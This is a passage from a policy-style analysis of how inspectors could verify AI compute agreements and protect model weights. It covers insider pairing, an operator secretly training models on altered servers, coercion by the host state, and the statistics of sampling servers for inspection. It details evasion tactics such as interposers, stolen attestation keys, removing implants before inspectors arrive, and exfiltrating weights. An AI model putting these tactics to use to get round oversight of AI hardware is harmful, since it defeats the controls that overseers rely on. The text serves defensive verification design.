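Making technicians work in pairs helps only if they can't choose their partners. Suppose an operator has 50 technicians working in 25 pairs, and a foreign agency has recruited two of the technicians. Those two could work together every day if they chose their own partners, but only about once in 49 shifts, or roughly every ten weeks, if a computer assigned the pairs at random. They would also need a reason to open a suitable server that day. Random pairing slows the attack, but a third person still has to look inside the server before the lid goes back on.

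The operator's security team receives the repair records and the partner's account, and can trust them if nobody under suspicion can change them. For Level 4, RAND suggests sending logs to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. An insider could not delete an entry already sent, but the diode would still transmit false entries.

Colleagues are another source of evidence. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organizations. In almost 40% of cases, somebody had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. This finding supports making reporting easy, but it also suggests that many insiders give no obvious warning.

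### The operator cheats

Suppose an agreement allows an operator to run existing AI models on 10,000 servers but not to train new ones. The operator secretly trains a model on 1,000 of the servers and alters them so that their attestations list only permitted software.

A data center operator can tamper with its own servers without any of its commercial controls failing, because it owns the lid sensors and the logs, writes the repair tickets, keeps the reference images and signs the custody endorsements. To open 1,000 lids, it can file 1,000 tickets for memory faults. An inspector who received all these records would find them consistent.

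Commercial audits don't solve this problem either. Outsiders who read EY's report about Apple's servers have to agree not to rely on it, and not to pass it on unless the law compels them to. An inspectorate would need the right to share its findings with the other parties to the agreement.

Inspectors have some evidence besides the operator's records. The chip maker knows how many processors it sold to the operator, employees may talk, and inspectors can examine servers directly. Inspectors can trust these sources more than the operator's records, although the same government may control both the operator and the chip maker if they are in the same country.

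The number of servers that the operator has to alter also depends on what the inspectors check. If they accept any report with a valid Intel signature, one key stolen as in TEE.fail could sign reports for all 1,000 servers. If they keep a list of declared processors and require a report from each under its own identifier, the operator has to compromise every server separately. Keeping this list takes little effort, and inspectors have some chance of noticing tampering on that scale.

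Target diffusion, Apple's method of spreading requests so that nobody can steer one person's data to a compromised server, would not reveal the forbidden training. The operator runs that training itself, so it never has to pass through the system that distributes user requests. The other 9,000 servers could keep protecting their users fully. Target diffusion might also make some rules harder to enforce, because an inspector looking for a suspicious pattern of use could not tell which requests came from the same person.

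A cheating operator can also use undeclared servers if it can get them. Seals and images give no information about a second data center unknown to inspectors, which is why Baker and colleagues want to track chips from the factory.

### The host state steps in

A host state can act secretly through the operator or openly with soldiers.

The US government can demand records from a company with a national security letter, which comes with a gag order that stops the company from telling its customer about the demand. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, it issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. Ordering a company to fit an interposer or hand over a signing key would probably require a different legal power, because it goes well beyond a demand for records. Other states may have broader powers and weaker courts.

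In that essay, the Ritual engineer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for the processors they sell. If so, a government could compel the chip maker to provide the keys and the cloud company to provide the encrypted data. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But a chip maker and a data center in the same country are not independent safeguards against that country's government.

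Tamper evidence is weak when a state secretly compels an operator to tamper with a server, because every record of the work can be accurate. A cleared technician opens the server on an approved ticket, with a colleague present, and closes it again, so only the purpose of the visit is improper. The operator has the evidence but cannot legally disclose it, and its customers see a valid certificate.

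Secrecy orders also weaken one of the main arguments for trusting cloud companies, that a single whistleblower could ruin them. An employee who exposes a secret government order, unlike one who exposes a criminal colleague, may go to prison. Some employees will also believe that the order serves their country. The Ritual engineer notes that the whistleblower argument depends on a particular legal and business setting and may not hold elsewhere.

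RAND assumes a foreign attacker in its estimates, and warns that a company will have much more trouble protecting its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

Under an international agreement, the host state may also be the party that wants to cheat. It can delay a visit, deny a visa or declare a building a military site. Inspectors then have no evidence from inside, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. For this to work, the agreement has to specify how long a state may delay a visit and what happens if it exceeds that limit.

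An open seizure is much easier to detect, even without a seal. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted, according to RAND. The concern after a seizure is what the new owners can do with the servers. If a service's certificates come from another country, staff there can revoke them so that users' devices stop sending data. Servers that erase their keys when someone opens them may also protect stored data.

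Neither measure stops the soldiers' government from using the chips for its own training. Offline licensing could, if the chips resisted tampering and the licenses came from abroad. But other states could then shut off the host state's computers, which many governments would reject. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which makes abuse less likely but may also slow the response.

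### The case for building on commercial practice

Despite these weaknesses, commercial practice has the large advantage of already being in use. Apple certifies thousands of servers in a single session, and server makers sign lists of parts. An inspectorate starting from nothing would need years to develop equivalent tools.

Cheating might also require too many people to stay secret. Baker and colleagues count the contributors named in the papers on several AI models and find 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many data center workers. But a state could use a smaller, carefully chosen team, and fewer people may be needed as AI takes over more of the work.

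Physically altering servers takes few people. If each server takes half an hour, ten technicians could alter 1,000 in 50 hours each, or a little more than a working week. A government could probably find ten people who would keep quiet. Changing a chip's design is harder to hide. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

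The strongest argument for tamper evidence is that illicit large-scale training needs many machines, and an inspector has to find only one altered server to expose the operator. With eight accelerators per server, 1,000 servers have 8,000, which is about the scale Baker and colleagues consider.

### How many servers inspectors would have to open

The formula for sampling boards on delivery also works for an agreement. Sensitivity again means the chance that an inspection recognizes an altered machine.

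If an operator alters 1,000 of 10,000 servers and inspectors check 50 with a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance that any particular altered server escapes detection is 1 − 0.9 × 50/10,000 = 0.9955. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.9955^1,000, or about 1%, so the inspectors have about a 99% chance of catching the operator.

That result depends heavily on the sensitivity. At 0.01, the same 50 inspections have only about a 5% chance of success.

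| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Sensitivity | 50 inspected | 500 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45% | 4.5% |

A sensitivity of 0.9 is plausible if the operator uses interposers and the inspector removes the memory modules to look for them. It could be near 0.01 if the operator fitted the interposers in March, copied each server's signing key and removed them before the inspectors arrived in June. At that sensitivity, inspectors would have to open about 4,600 servers to have a 99% chance of finding tampering. If the inspection cannot reveal at all that keys were stolen, opening all 10,000 servers will find nothing. Inspectors would do better with a reliable count of how often someone has opened each case.

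The operator can also lower the sensitivity during the visit by removing interposers from the sampled servers before inspectors open them. About five of the 50 sampled servers would contain one. If each removal takes five minutes, a single technician who saw the list of sampled servers could remove all five in 25 minutes. Inspectors should therefore be beside the racks before anyone draws the sample, and watch each chosen server until it is open.

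Spreading the work over several sites doesn't help the operator if inspectors visit all of them. If the operator alters 100 of the 10,000 servers at each of ten sites, inspecting 50 servers per site still gives about a 99% chance of finding an altered one. The chance falls to about 74% if inspectors visit only three sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with around 5,000 chips each could combine to train a large model, so an agreement that exempts small sites could leave a serious gap.

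A thief may need to alter only one server to steal a model's weights, because a server that runs a protected model has to decrypt at least part of it and may hold a key to the rest. If one server in 10,000 has been altered, inspecting 50 gives a 0.45% chance of finding it. Inspecting every server would raise that to 90%, but the thief might already have the key by then.

A limit on how much data can leave the building helps more here, because it works even if nobody finds the implant. For Level 5, RAND would allow no more than 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network by any route. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take more than three years to steal. The guards would still have to make sure nobody carried it out on a drive.

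### What an agreement would have to add

Apple already requires three of its own teams to take part in certifying a server. An agreement could keep this kind of process and make an inspector one of the required signers, so that no server entered service without an outsider's approval. The draft treaty cites a similar rule in the US meat industry, where slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are on site.

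In an agreement between two rival states, each side would inspect the other. Baker and colleagues note that a state may find it easier to trust a neutral third party, but a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. Inspectors need the right to arrive unannounced and to choose which servers to check, whoever employs them.

The inspectors also need reference images that the operator did not supply. The two sides could pick boards at random from the production line, image them together and take several apart to check for implants. Each side would keep a copy of the images and a signed hash of the full set, so neither could later replace an image unnoticed. They would have to repeat the process whenever the factory changed a part, or inspectors would soon find many harmless differences.

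The chips themselves are harder to check, because imaging a whole server processor could take years. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, scanning the copies in parallel and looking only at the parts that matter for security. This would be faster but much more expensive, and it would destroy many chips. Inspectors would also need the chip's design to compare with the images, and would have to check the design for backdoors.

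Between visits, inspectors have to rely on equipment whose records the operator cannot edit. A counter on each server could record every time the server is opened and sign the total with a key that the inspectors recognize. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like those at nuclear facilities, but only as a supplement, because a determined state could get around them. A data diode can protect the footage once it has left the camera, but inspectors still have to confirm that the camera is filming the real server hall.

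The operator will worry that this equipment is spying on it. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, public designs and that the operator limit how much data leaves the building.

Repairs need joint control too, because they give the operator an excuse to open any server. If technicians opened each of the 10,000 servers once every two years, they would open 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. At half an hour each, the repairs would take seven hours a day. One inspector per shift could watch nearly all of them if the operator did them in a single room. Both sides could seal the store of spare parts, photograph the memory slots before the lid went back on, and record the new total on the server's counter. Urgent repairs at night would be a problem, but the operator could leave a failed server switched off until morning.

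### Objections about secrecy and cost

A Level 5 site is supposed to keep out people like inspectors from a rival state. Thiergart and colleagues allow only vetted staff near protected machines without an escort, while a verification regime would bring foreign officials to the same racks. Restricting access and allowing inspection are both reasonable demands, and an agreement has to satisfy both.

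Part of the solution is for inspectors never to see a running server. The operator can shut down the server they choose and remove its drives while they watch. Without power, its ordinary memory soon loses its contents. The inspectors can then examine the board in a jointly guarded room and take away only the result. The operator's staff would escort them throughout, as host countries have done for decades in nuclear arms control. The escorts would have to know what an interposer looks like, because a dishonest inspector could install one as easily as a dishonest technician.

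Publishing the inspection methods could also help a cheater prepare. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might publish some methods, so that experts can test them, and keep others confidential. This seems sensible, although the inspected state may suspect that a secret method is a cover for spying.

The cost depends on which measures an agreement includes. Opening 50 servers takes a small team a few days, but Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Fitting a sensor to every AI chip in the world's data centers would mean making and installing millions of devices, though one per rack might be enough for an agreement that allowed larger errors.

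In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) argues that verifiable hardware would also bring commercial benefits. Foreign customers could check that a US cloud company kept their data confidential, and buyers of US chips could show that they were following export rules. Signed evidence that customers can check from abroad could plausibly bring these benefits. The benefits are less likely to cover the cost of inspectors and board imaging, which ordinary customers have never had and may not miss.

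Delay could be a bigger problem than the price of the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They argue that companies must start years ahead, because nobody can build secure facilities or redesign accelerators at short notice. If governments suddenly reached an agreement, for example after a serious accident, inspectors would have to work with existing buildings and chips. They could begin by counting servers, recording processor identifiers, installing cameras and supervising repairs, none of which requires a new chip.
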